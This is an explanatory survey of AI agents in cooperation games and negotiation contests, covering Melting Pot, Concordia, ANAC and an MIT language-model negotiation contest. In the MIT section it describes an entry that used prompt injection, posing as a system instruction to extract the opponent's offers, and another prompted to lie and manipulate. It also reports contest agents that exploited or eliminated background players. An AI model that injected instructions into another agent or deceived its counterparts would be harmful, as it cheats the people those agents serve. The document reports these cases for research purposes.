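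These were also single games, in which defection always pays more. Defecting is therefore an error only if the model's task was to help the group, and the prompts did not specify a goal. The wording may also have encouraged cooperation, because it described the cooperative move in the dilemma as giving points to a partner. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose that move in 96 of 100 trials, but cooperated only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's games, where the options were labeled only with letters and payoffs.

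Li and Shirado's repeated games are more relevant to the tournaments. Groups of four models played ten rounds without being told how long the game would last. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but each additional o1 lowered the group's total. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more, and groups with two of each ended up cooperating less than half the time. Like Joss in Axelrod's first tournament, o1 finished ahead of its partners but did not score well.

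In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in a game with rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups, and then decided how many tokens to contribute to that group's project. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In one group, members could then spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

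| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
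| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every other model. Each player would have earned 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if no one contributed. Llama's contributions were close to the 18.3 tokens that people averaged in the original experiment. But people relied mainly on punishment, while all the models gave more rewards than punishments.

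The three versions of o3-mini, which differ only in how much they reason, complicate the paper's conclusion. The average contribution rose with more reasoning, but the payoff fell, probably in part because the versions that reasoned more also used punishment more often relative to rewards. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps cooperation, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high-reasoning version only once. But it suggests that the amount of reasoning alone does not explain the gap between the two kinds of model.

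Reasoning seems to make some models more likely to find the selfish answer when a game has one, but how a developer trains a model appears to matter more. Results from 2026 support this. In Affonso's games, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it, a far smaller difference than those between developers. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to make cooperation worthwhile, finds that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas with or without reasoning. GPT-5, a reasoning model, cooperated until the last round in all of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games.

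### A game of collective risk

Players can fail in a social dilemma by cooperating too much as well as too little. Early studies focused mainly on overuse of shared resources. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that in GovSim, a 2024 simulation of resources such as a fishery, smaller models consistently used up the common stock despite good intentions. Newer models can instead keep contributing when there is nothing to gain from it.

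Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total at least 120 units, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability p.

An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) units on average, where p is the risk of loss. At a risk of 10% that is 36 units, so the group does better by contributing nothing. At 90% it is 4 units, so the group should meet the target. The two options are equally good at 50%.

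The five models, each from a different company, were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although this could only cost them money.

More neutral wording did not change this pattern, even though the original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. The difficulty of the calculation doesn't always explain the pattern either, because several models correctly identified in separate questions which option paid more at each level of risk, but still contributed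 much the same amount.

The models also responded poorly to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five programs that never contributed, so the group could not reach its target. The best reply was to contribute nothing, but every model contributed something. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that models behaved the same in fixed networks as in one-off encounters, whereas people's cooperation can depend on whether they keep meeting the same neighbours. The models also responded less to what others did.

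This weakness may not show in groups of identical models, because six players who each contribute 2 units every round reach the target exactly. When Huynh and colleagues mixed two models in a group, one player that stopped contributing in the last round was often enough to make a group with no surplus miss the target. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach it.

Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs, and found that the answer depended on population size. Within a single group of six, all players face the same risk of disaster, so whoever contributes least expects to keep the most, even if the group fails. Copying therefore favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, the model that contributed exactly an equal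 share did best at moderate and high risk. A low contributor could still earn more than its own partners, but it also had to compete with agents from groups that had avoided the disaster.

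## Do contests for cooperative agents reward cooperation?

Many of the language models described so far played copies of themselves or a few fixed strategies, but agents in wider use would also meet strangers. Since 2021, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have built tests of how well agents cooperate with players they have never met, and have used these tests in public contests. They address a weakness of Axelrod's tournaments, where the results depended on which strategies were entered and entrants could partly predict what those would be.

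### Testing agents on strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the approach for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Melting Pot is a collection of small video-game worlds. Developers can train agents in a world for as long as they like. The organisers then test the agents in the same world with a background population, a set of co-players that the agents did not meet in training. A scenario is a combination of a world and a background population, and held-out scenarios are those that developers cannot see in advance.

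Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so it needs cars that drive well in both cases. Melting Pot therefore varies how many of the players are submitted agents.

| Arrangement | Who plays | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ("resident") | Mostly submitted agents, with a few strangers | Whether the agents' cooperation survives contact with unfamiliar players |
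| Minority ("visitor") | Mostly strangers, with one or a few submitted agents | Whether an agent can notice the local conventions and follow them |
| Universalisation | Only copies of one submitted agent | What happens if everyone behaves the same way |

Agents that always defect do badly among copies of themselves, and those that always cooperate are easy to exploit. An agent that has to pass both of the first two tests without knowing which one it faces should therefore need some form of conditional cooperation.

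The main score is the average return of the submitted agents, leaving out the background players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios. It does not use the total return of all players as the main score because some of the worlds are zero-sum, so the total there is always zero. It suggests measuring the effect on background players separately, as a possible sign of how the agents would affect people.

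### The Melting Pot contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report on a 2023 competition that used four of these worlds.

| World | Players | The conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Players collect items that stand for cooperation or defection, and the items they carry determine the payoffs when two players meet |
| Clean Up | 7 | Apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river |
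| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Berries ripen faster if one colour dominates, but players prefer different colours |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players earn rewards by claiming walls, and can break into other rooms and shoot the occupants |

In the first phase, 73 teams tested agents on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then created 51 held-out scenarios and let teams practise on 12 of these for ten days, but teams saw only their scores. In the final, the organisers ran entries from 23 teams 80 times on each of the 51 scenarios. They ranked teams by average score, on a scale where 0 is the worst result of earlier baseline methods and 1 is the best. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1.

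The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each world instead of training its agents. In two of the worlds, these rules made the agents coordinate with their own copies. In Territory: Rooms, each agent began by turning and firing a beam in a fixed sequence, so any neighbour that did not do the same had to be a background player. The agents later broke through walls to take more territory and tried to shoot any background players they could reach. In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others went to pick apples.

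The opening moves in Territory: Rooms served the same purpose as the Southampton teams' passwords. However, Southampton's followers gave up points to help a leader, whereas every Marlshmallows agent counted equally towards the team's average. In the prisoner's dilemma world, the winner's agents preferred the items that stand for defection. Trivedi and colleagues analysed eight entries in detail and estimated that the winner was the weakest of them in this world.

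Other teams had the same idea. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma world was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. But its agents had trouble telling the two groups apart, and constant cooperation scored better than constant defection, so the team trained them to cooperate with everyone.

Teams with high scores often left the background players with low returns, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. One video of Territory: Rooms shows two submitted agents killing the only background player and then sharing the territory. In a Clean Up scenario, the background players would clean the river if a submitted agent started cleaning. The submitted agents got them to start and then left to eat apples.

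The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that promote social welfare, but the ranking measured only how well agents achieved their own goals. They chose scenarios in which an agent could do well while helping others, though it could sometimes do well without helping them. In one public scenario, for example, the submitted agents visit a population of unconditional cooperators. A visitor gains by defecting against one of them, but with the usual payoffs this lowers the pair's total from 6 points to 5.

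Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between submitted and background players, and had not considered hand-written agents. They also note that the top two teams did very well in a few worlds and badly in others, and that a ranking based on each world separately would have discouraged this. They recommend that future contests use several measures of social welfare.

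### Inferring abilities from scores

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the top entries were good at cooperating or at something else. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios using a list of 16 demands it could make on agents, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only the demands associated with lower scores, since a demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, treating newcomers well, coping with time pressure and being a visitor.

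Their model gives each entry an ability between 0 and 1 for each demand, and a "base chance" that applies when a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario, also between 0 and 1, is the product of seven factors:

expected score = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇,

where each factor is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand and its base chance if not. Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6. Its expected score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario with none of the seven demands, and 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44, in one that requires only reciprocity. Because the factors are multiplied, a strong ability cannot make up for a weak one. Tešić and colleagues used Bayesian statistics to work backwards from each entry's scores to the abilities that would best explain them.

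High-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well in scenarios with none of the seven demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Entries did not differ much in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure, possibly because few scenarios required these abilities. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams, including some that trained their agents, may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation did not help.

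This is plausible, but the statistics alone do not establish it. A scenario without the seven demands may still require one of the cooperative abilities that the researchers removed from the model. The model also does not account for differences between worlds, so an entry that was good at Territory: Rooms might appear to have a high base chance. The low returns of background players are more direct evidence that a high score did not require helping others.

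### The Concordia contest

Many of the same organisers ran a contest for language-model agents in 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced it in *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024), using much the same definition of cooperative intelligence. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

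Agents in Concordia read a description of their situation and write what they try to do. A game master, which also uses a language model, decides what happens next. Every entry ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams could not win by paying for a better one. They submitted only the code around the model, such as its prompts, memory and calculations. There were 25 final entries and five kinds of scenario.

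| Scenario | The conflict | Abilities the organisers thought it required |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Merchants gain from agreeing on a price, but each wants a better one | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour collective action | Workers can win higher wages by striking together, but each loses pay by striking | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| Pub coordination | Friends want to meet at the same pub but have different favourites | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
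| Reality show | Contestants talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
| State formation | Two villages must agree on an alliance against raiders and satisfy their own people | Negotiation, persuasion |

The organisers tested the entries on 14 held-out scenarios, which changed the time, the place, the number of players and the background population. As in Melting Pot, copies of the submitted agent were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 was the highest. The average score was 0.426. Entries did rather poorly in most scenarios, but they averaged more than 0.5 in several and almost 0.9 in one.

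An average of 0.426 is a normalized score, not the rate at which the agents cooperated. In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, steady joint cooperation would score only 0.6 on such a scale, because it earns 3 points a round and the maximum is the 5 points for defecting alone.

Smith and colleagues estimate that scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these abilities a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. They emphasise that entries were weak at persuasion and enforcing norms. Persuasion was the main ability that distinguished the best entries from a baseline agent, while the worst entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

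These estimates are better at showing which scenarios were hard than at explaining why. The organisers listed persuasion for every kind of scenario except haggling, so its estimated effect depends heavily on how haggling compares with the other four. Only the pub scenarios required coordination, and only the reality show required following conventions, so anything else that made those scenarios difficult could be mistaken for weakness in those two abilities.

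The organisers ranked entries using Elo, a chess rating system that estimates strength from wins and losses. The top five and the baseline agent then played one another.

| Agent | First-stage rank | First-stage Elo | Final Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 1538 |
| Loss aversion agent | 5 | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 1476 |
| Baseline | 16 | 1477 | 1459 |
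| MegaMind | 1 | 1588 | 1433 |

MegaMind went from first place to last, though its original lead was small. On the usual Elo scale, its 26-point lead over fifth place corresponds to winning only 54% of the time. Three alternative ranking methods put it fourth in the final and the baseline last, but all of them gave the same top three. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while the winner, cgcal, looked for common ground between the other agents while still pursuing its own profit. One final among six agents is weak evidence that the more cooperative approach is better, and the agents also faced different opponents in the final than they had before.

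Two entries tried to recognise their own copies, as the Melting Pot winner had, but they finished 20th and 23rd in the first-stage ranking of 26 agents, including the baseline. Gemma 2 may have been too unreliable to carry out such plans, since entrants often found that their agents' actions did not match what they said. Gemma 2 is also far weaker than current models, so the scores are a poor guide to what language-model agents can do now.

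### How much do held-out tests fix?

Several Concordia entrants reported that their agents did much better on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, possibly because teams had fitted their agents to the scenarios they could see. A contest decided on public scenarios would not have revealed this difference. Held-out tests are therefore an improvement on Axelrod's second tournament, whose entrants had a good idea of what to expect.

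The protection was weaker in Melting Pot. The 51 held-out scenarios were variations on the public ones, and the organisers later found them more similar than they had intended. Teams had also received scores on 12 of the held-out scenarios before the final. The public scenarios for the prisoner's dilemma world included background players that defect forever after one, two or three defections against them. From these, one team knew roughly how the final opponents would behave, though it had never seen them. It concluded that such players encouraged defection and designed its agents accordingly.

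The results still depend on the field when it is hidden. *CoopEval* points out that in games where players' interests partly overlap, an agent's performance can be measured only relative to a population. Axelrod's entrants supplied that population, whereas the organisers of these contests supplied most of it. They created altruists, free riders and several kinds of reciprocator, and in Concordia they based these agents on their own intuitions about common human behaviour.

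The organisers' definition of cooperation matters just as much. Both contests scored agents mainly on their own returns and relied on the scenarios to make cooperation profitable. Smith and colleagues aimed for scenarios in which an agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. But they also included some uncooperative background populations, and they say the test scenarios offered multiple opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour, so an agent could earn some points without cooperating.

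Scoring agents on everyone's total return would create the opposite problem, because an agent could score well by letting others exploit it. With the usual payoffs, cooperating with a constant defector raises the total from 2 points to 5. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward were often less robust with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own. Reporting the submitted agents' returns separately from the background players' would reveal both exploitation and excessive generosity, but organisers would still have to decide how to weigh the two returns in a ranking.

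### Newer tests of language-model agents

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a 2025 contest with 944 agents from 76 teams. One of its four games was an iterated prisoner's dilemma for three players, who could exchange messages before each choice. Entrants played one another, as in Axelrod's tournaments, and the organisers rated them with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo that also handles more than two players. The ratings were fairly easy to interpret in the prisoner's dilemma, but less so in Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, where an agent could gain by making fewer invalid moves than its opponents. The organisers have since chosen a fixed set of strong entries that rarely made invalid moves to serve as opponents for future agents. This makes results easier to compare over time, but anyone can now tune an agent to beat that set.

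Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, instead hid the rules of the game. They adapted Clean Up and a similar world with a shared orchard, where apples grow back only if players leave other apples nearby. In Clean Up, agents had to discover which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste, and there were 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. Five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps each under the same rules. They could not communicate, but each could keep notes from one trial to the next.

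Guo and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in teams of identical copies. Most teams got better at cleaning the river after the first trial, but fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. One agent wrote that it could rely on the others to clean while it harvested. Every team stripped the orchard before a trial ended. Claude's team made it last much longer than the other teams did, but from the third trial on, almost all its agents concluded that restraint would not benefit them because the others would take the apples anyway.

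The researchers then put five different models in one team. In the orchard, Claude stopped leaving apples to grow back once it saw the others taking them, and the team stripped the trees as early as the other models' own teams had. In Clean Up, Claude kept cleaning even though two of the other models had almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any team of identical models except Claude's own. But Claude earned far less than it had among its copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most from the change of partners. Guo and colleagues tried only three sets of hidden rules in each world, so the size of these effects is uncertain. A contest that scored agents on their own returns would have penalized Claude for cleaning, although the other players' harvests depended on that work.

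## What wins when agents negotiate with each other?

In Concordia's haggling scenario, agents tried to agree on a price. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector can score 5 points against a cooperator without its consent, because a negotiator gets nothing until the other side accepts an offer. A deal creates a surplus, the amount by which the two sides together are better off than without a deal, and its terms divide that surplus between them. Many divisions leave both sides better off, so no single move counts as cooperating, and one side exploits the other by getting lopsided terms.

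Negotiation researchers call the total surplus from a deal "value created" and one side's share of it "value claimed". A contest can rank agents by either measure or by how many deals they reach.

### A worked example

Suppose a seller and a buyer negotiate over the price and delivery of a machine. With standard delivery, the machine is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $60, so a deal creates $40 of value. Express delivery adds $30 to the machine's value for the buyer and only $10 to the seller's cost, so a deal creates $60. If the agents negotiate only over price and leave delivery as standard, they miss out on $20 between them, whatever price they agree on.

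In the next example, three sellers all offer express delivery but ask different prices. Buyers have other options and are more likely to walk away from a poor offer. The closing rates in the table are invented.

| Seller | Price | Seller's gain per deal | Buyer's gain per deal | Deals closed | Seller's average gain | Average value created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | $115 | $45 | $15 | 50% | $22.50 | $30 |
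| Moderate | $100 | $30 | $30 | 90% | $27 | $54 |
| Soft | $80 | $10 | $50 | 100% | $10 | $60 |

The tough seller claims the most per deal, the moderate seller has the highest average gain when failed talks count as zero, and the soft seller closes the most deals and creates the most value. If winning means gaining more than the other side and failed talks are ignored, the tough seller wins every time. It would also overtake the moderate seller on average gain if more than 60% of its talks ended in a deal, so how tough an agent should be depends on how readily its opponents walk away.

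### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

Computer scientists have held the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) every year since 2010. It grew from 7 teams to 24 in its first six years (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*, 2015). By 2025 it had 42 teams.

*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2011 contest. Two agents took turns making offers that covered up to eight issues. Each agent had its own private scores for the options and weights for the issues, which together gave every possible deal a value between 0 and 1. Agents had three minutes to agree and scored nothing if they failed. In half of the final-round scenarios, delay also reduced the value of a deal. A deal worth u counted as u × dᵗ, where d was a discount factor and t ran from 0 at the start to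 1 at the deadline. In a scenario about buying a laptop, d was 0.424, so a deal worth 0.8 at the start was worth 0.34 at the deadline. The contest ranked agents by the average value they obtained.

The winners had less in common than the nice programs that led Axelrod's tournaments. The organisers' 2015 history concludes that no strategy was best in every scenario, and that results depended on the number of possible deals, how far the two sides' interests conflicted, and the opponent. The 2011 analysis found that the strongest agents exploited opponents that conceded steadily. Against an opponent that never conceded, some accepted a poor deal and others held out and got nothing. The agents that adapted most to their opponents did well against many kinds of opponent but did not necessarily win. Some agents ranked highly only because the field contained weak opponents, and did poorly against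 the top agents or copies of themselves.

Baarslag and colleagues concluded from these contests that "it does not pay to be too nice", because uncooperative agents exploit nice ones. By "nice" they meant willing to concede, whereas Axelrod meant never defecting first. The 2012 winner, CUHKAgent, tried to make offers its opponent would accept without being exploited. A 2011 entry called Nice Tit-for-Tat came closer to Axelrod's idea. *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (2016) explains that the agent estimated its opponent's preferences and used them to reciprocate its opponent's moves.

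Much of the sophistication may have been unnecessary. The computer scientist Dave de Jonge later tested MiCRO, a strategy that makes a minimal concession in reply to each new offer and does not model its opponent. According to de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), MiCRO outperformed the strongest entries from four years of ANAC. They attribute this to regularities in the competition's scenarios, so the result may not hold for bargaining in general.

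Simple methods also did well in the 2025 supply-chain league, where agents ran factories and negotiated with several suppliers or customers at once. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that, for the second year in a row, the winners relied more on rules of thumb for that market than on models of their opponents. Three agents shared first prize in one track. One concentrated on avoiding losses, one adjusted its targets to its estimate of the market, and one tried to share the surplus fairly to reach agreements quickly. Their scores were 1.0896, 1.0895 and 1.0892, so the agent that tried to share fairly did about as well as the other two.

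### Warm and dominant agents

ANAC's agents mostly exchanged offers, but in February 2025 Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT held a contest in which language models negotiated in conversation. Each entrant wrote a prompt, rather than code, telling an agent how to negotiate, and refined it in practice talks over a used lamp. In the tournament, every agent met every other in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair scenario was only about price, while the other two involved several issues, so agents could create value through trade-offs. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports more than 180,000 negotiations, although an early version of the study reported about 120,000.

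The researchers had another language model, GPT-4.5, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and empathetic) and dominance (being assertive and competitive). One of the researchers checked some of the ratings by scoring the same prompts independently. An agent could score high on both traits. "Therapist 2.0", which was prompted to build rapport above all and also to get as much value as it could, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. "The Art of the Deal", which was prompted to lie and manipulate to win, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance.

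After each negotiation, the agents also rated how satisfactory it was. The table shows the researchers' estimates for the scenarios with several issues, converted into the difference between scores of 0 and 100 on each trait.

| Outcome | Warmth from 0 to 100 | Dominance from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of negotiations that ended in a deal | 57% to 73% | No clear difference |
| Agent's own points, all negotiations | +259 | No clear difference |
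| Agent's own points, deals only | −61 | +41 |
| Value created, all negotiations | +547 | No clear difference |
| Value created, deals only | No clear difference | −11 |
| Other side's rating, all negotiations | +0.6 | No clear difference |
| Other side's rating, deals only | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Like the moderate seller in the example, warm agents claimed slightly fewer points per deal (the average was about 1,800) but earned more overall because they reached more deals. Dominant agents claimed slightly more per deal. In the chair scenario, warm agents again reached more deals, but neither warmth nor dominance was clearly related to the price an agent obtained.

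Warm agents did better almost entirely because they reached more deals. When two agents made a deal, the value they created was usually within 100 points of 4,300, so total value largely reflected the number of deals. The other side's ratings followed the same pattern. Deal rate, value created and ratings are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence that warmth works.

The relationship was also weak, with warmth and dominance together explaining less than 1% of the variation in points, value created and ratings. Entrants chose how warm to make their agents, so warmth may partly reflect how carefully they wrote their prompts. One of the coldest entries, "Loser", was prompted to be the worst negotiator possible. A better test would add warm or cold instructions at random to otherwise identical prompts.

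Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article on the contest, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end up without a deal. The estimates in the table suggest that the problem was coldness more than dominance. An agent called The Art of the Deal often failed because other agents walked away, while Therapist 2.0, which was nearly as dominant but much warmer, did well on deals, value claimed and ratings. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with bad treatment.

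Two of the most successful entries used methods designed for language models. NegoMate, the overall winner, was instructed to reason in writing before each negotiation about its goals, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. Its prompt also included safeguards to stop opponents from obtaining this analysis. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for value created, value claimed and ratings from its counterparts.

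Inject+Voss claimed the most value through prompt injection, which hides instructions to a model in text it should treat as ordinary input. It sent its opponent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking for the opponent's opening, middle and final offers and promising that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. It then held out for the best terms the opponent had revealed. Inject+Voss would have won a ranking by value claimed alone, but the overall ranking also included opponents' ratings, which put it in the bottom 4% of agents.

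### Competing for scarce partners

In all these contests, an agent that reached a deal kept it, but in many markets a rival can offer the other side something better. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested this in a simulated freight market, where shippers pay carriers to move goods. Every shipper bargained over price with every carrier at the same time, for up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then paired the two sides, giving priority to the cheapest carriers and the highest-paying shippers. An agent could agree on a price and still go unmatched, which meant a score of zero.

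The researchers built nine kinds of agent and ran all of them on both sides of the market. They also created shortages by removing every possible pair of agents from one side, one pair at a time. The table shows how often each carrier found a match and its average margin over the route's reference price, which ranged from $800 to $3,000.

| Type of carrier agent | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
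|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning, offers and acceptances (ML2) | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained without rivals (RL) | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Optimisation, tracking the opponent's offers (OPT2) | 80%, $84 | 91%, $114 | 69%, $64 |
| Optimisation, simpler version (OPT) | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| Search (IS) | 69%, $71 | 82%, $115 | 23%, $31 |
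| Imitation learning, offers only (ML) | 89%, $46 | 94%, $61 | 86%, $60 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained with rivals (RL2) | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| Rules that weigh a deal now against waiting (RV) | 92%, −$22 | 93%, $0 | 89%, −$40 |
| Fixed rules (R) | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

In the balanced market, ranking the agents by matches instead of margin would almost reverse their order. The fixed-rule agent found a match most often and lost the most money, because it kept agreeing to prices below the reference price. The top four agents by margin were statistically tied.

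RL shows the danger of being too tough when rivals are competing for the same customers. It had the highest margin when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it earned about $250 per match, against about $105 for ML2, but it matched so rarely that its average was lower. RL had trained in separate negotiations with one opponent at a time, so in training it had never lost an agreed deal to a rival.

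RL2, which trained against rivals, kept finding matches but on poor terms. The researchers traced the poor terms to an input that tracked how the agent's other negotiations were going. The input stayed at a neutral value throughout training, so RL2 never learned to use it, and the researchers held it at that value in the tournament too. Training against rivals may not explain RL2's stable match rate, since the fixed-rule agent's match rate was just as steady without any training.

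The results for shippers were different. In the balanced market, eight of the nine types earned average profits between $1,039 and $1,125, while RL2 earned $788. ML2 and OPT2, which were among the best carriers, came eighth and seventh. When carriers were scarce, no shipper did significantly better than any other. The tournament therefore doesn't identify a best method of negotiating, even within its own market.

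### What the small language models can show

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each played 40 negotiations as a carrier and 40 as a shipper, alongside three rivals: ML2, OPT2 and the fixed-rule agent. In 36 comparisons with ML2 or OPT2, the models did significantly worse in 32 and significantly better in none.

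Against the fixed-rule agent, they had 10 significant losses and 4 wins. Two of the wins are misleading. As carriers, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-R1 70B found a match in only 38% and 3% of their negotiations, respectively. They came out ahead mainly because a failed negotiation scored zero, while the fixed-rule agent lost an average of $61.

The best model was Llama 3.3 70B. As a shipper it averaged $1,264, more than any rival, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 70B failed almost completely because it usually exceeded the 90-second time limit. The computer's graphics card had too little memory for a model that size, so the failure reflects the equipment more than the model's bargaining. Some smaller models broke the format rules. DeepSeek-R1 7B, for example, lost one negotiation by trying three times to accept an offer while also naming a price.

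These results show that small models with one fixed prompt can lose to specialised software at a numerical task. They are weak evidence about frontier models, which are far more capable and less likely to fail because of formatting or slow hardware. GPT-5, for example, matched or outperformed business-school students who had just taken a semester of negotiation training. A current model could also write an optimiser like OPT2 and let it make the offers, which the tournament did not test. The researchers all work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. They have published their code and data.

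Differences in ability affect who gains. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes tests of retail bargaining in which buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable.

### Axelrod's advice and the choice of score

Vaccaro compares the success of warm agents to that of nice strategies in Axelrod's tournaments, but the parallel is looser than it sounds. Axelrod called programs nice because of their moves. Warmth here refers to the style of a prompt, so Therapist 2.0 counted as warm even though it tried to extract all the value it could. Nice programs also did well because they met the same opponent many times and could build on earlier cooperation. The MIT agents negotiated each deal as a single encounter, so warmth had to help within that one conversation, by keeping the other side from walking away.

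This also helps reconcile the MIT result with ANAC's warning about being too nice. An agent can be friendly without conceding much. Language models may respond to friendliness because they learned from human writing, but a program that sees only offers can't respond to it.

Axelrod's advice against envy applies better here. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents negotiated over how to split $100, and neither got anything if they failed to agree. When the second agent was instructed to be cunning and insult its opponent, it got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. Without those instructions, it almost never did. Yet its average payoff was about $49 either way, because the insults also caused more talks to fail.

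Counting deals can also be misleading. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretically ideal negotiator. With the cost of delay included, the models' share fell to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the ideal negotiator. A deal may also be worse for the user than no deal. Stanford HAI describes an agent that bought a $1,000 iPhone for $900 on behalf of someone who had hoped to spend $500.

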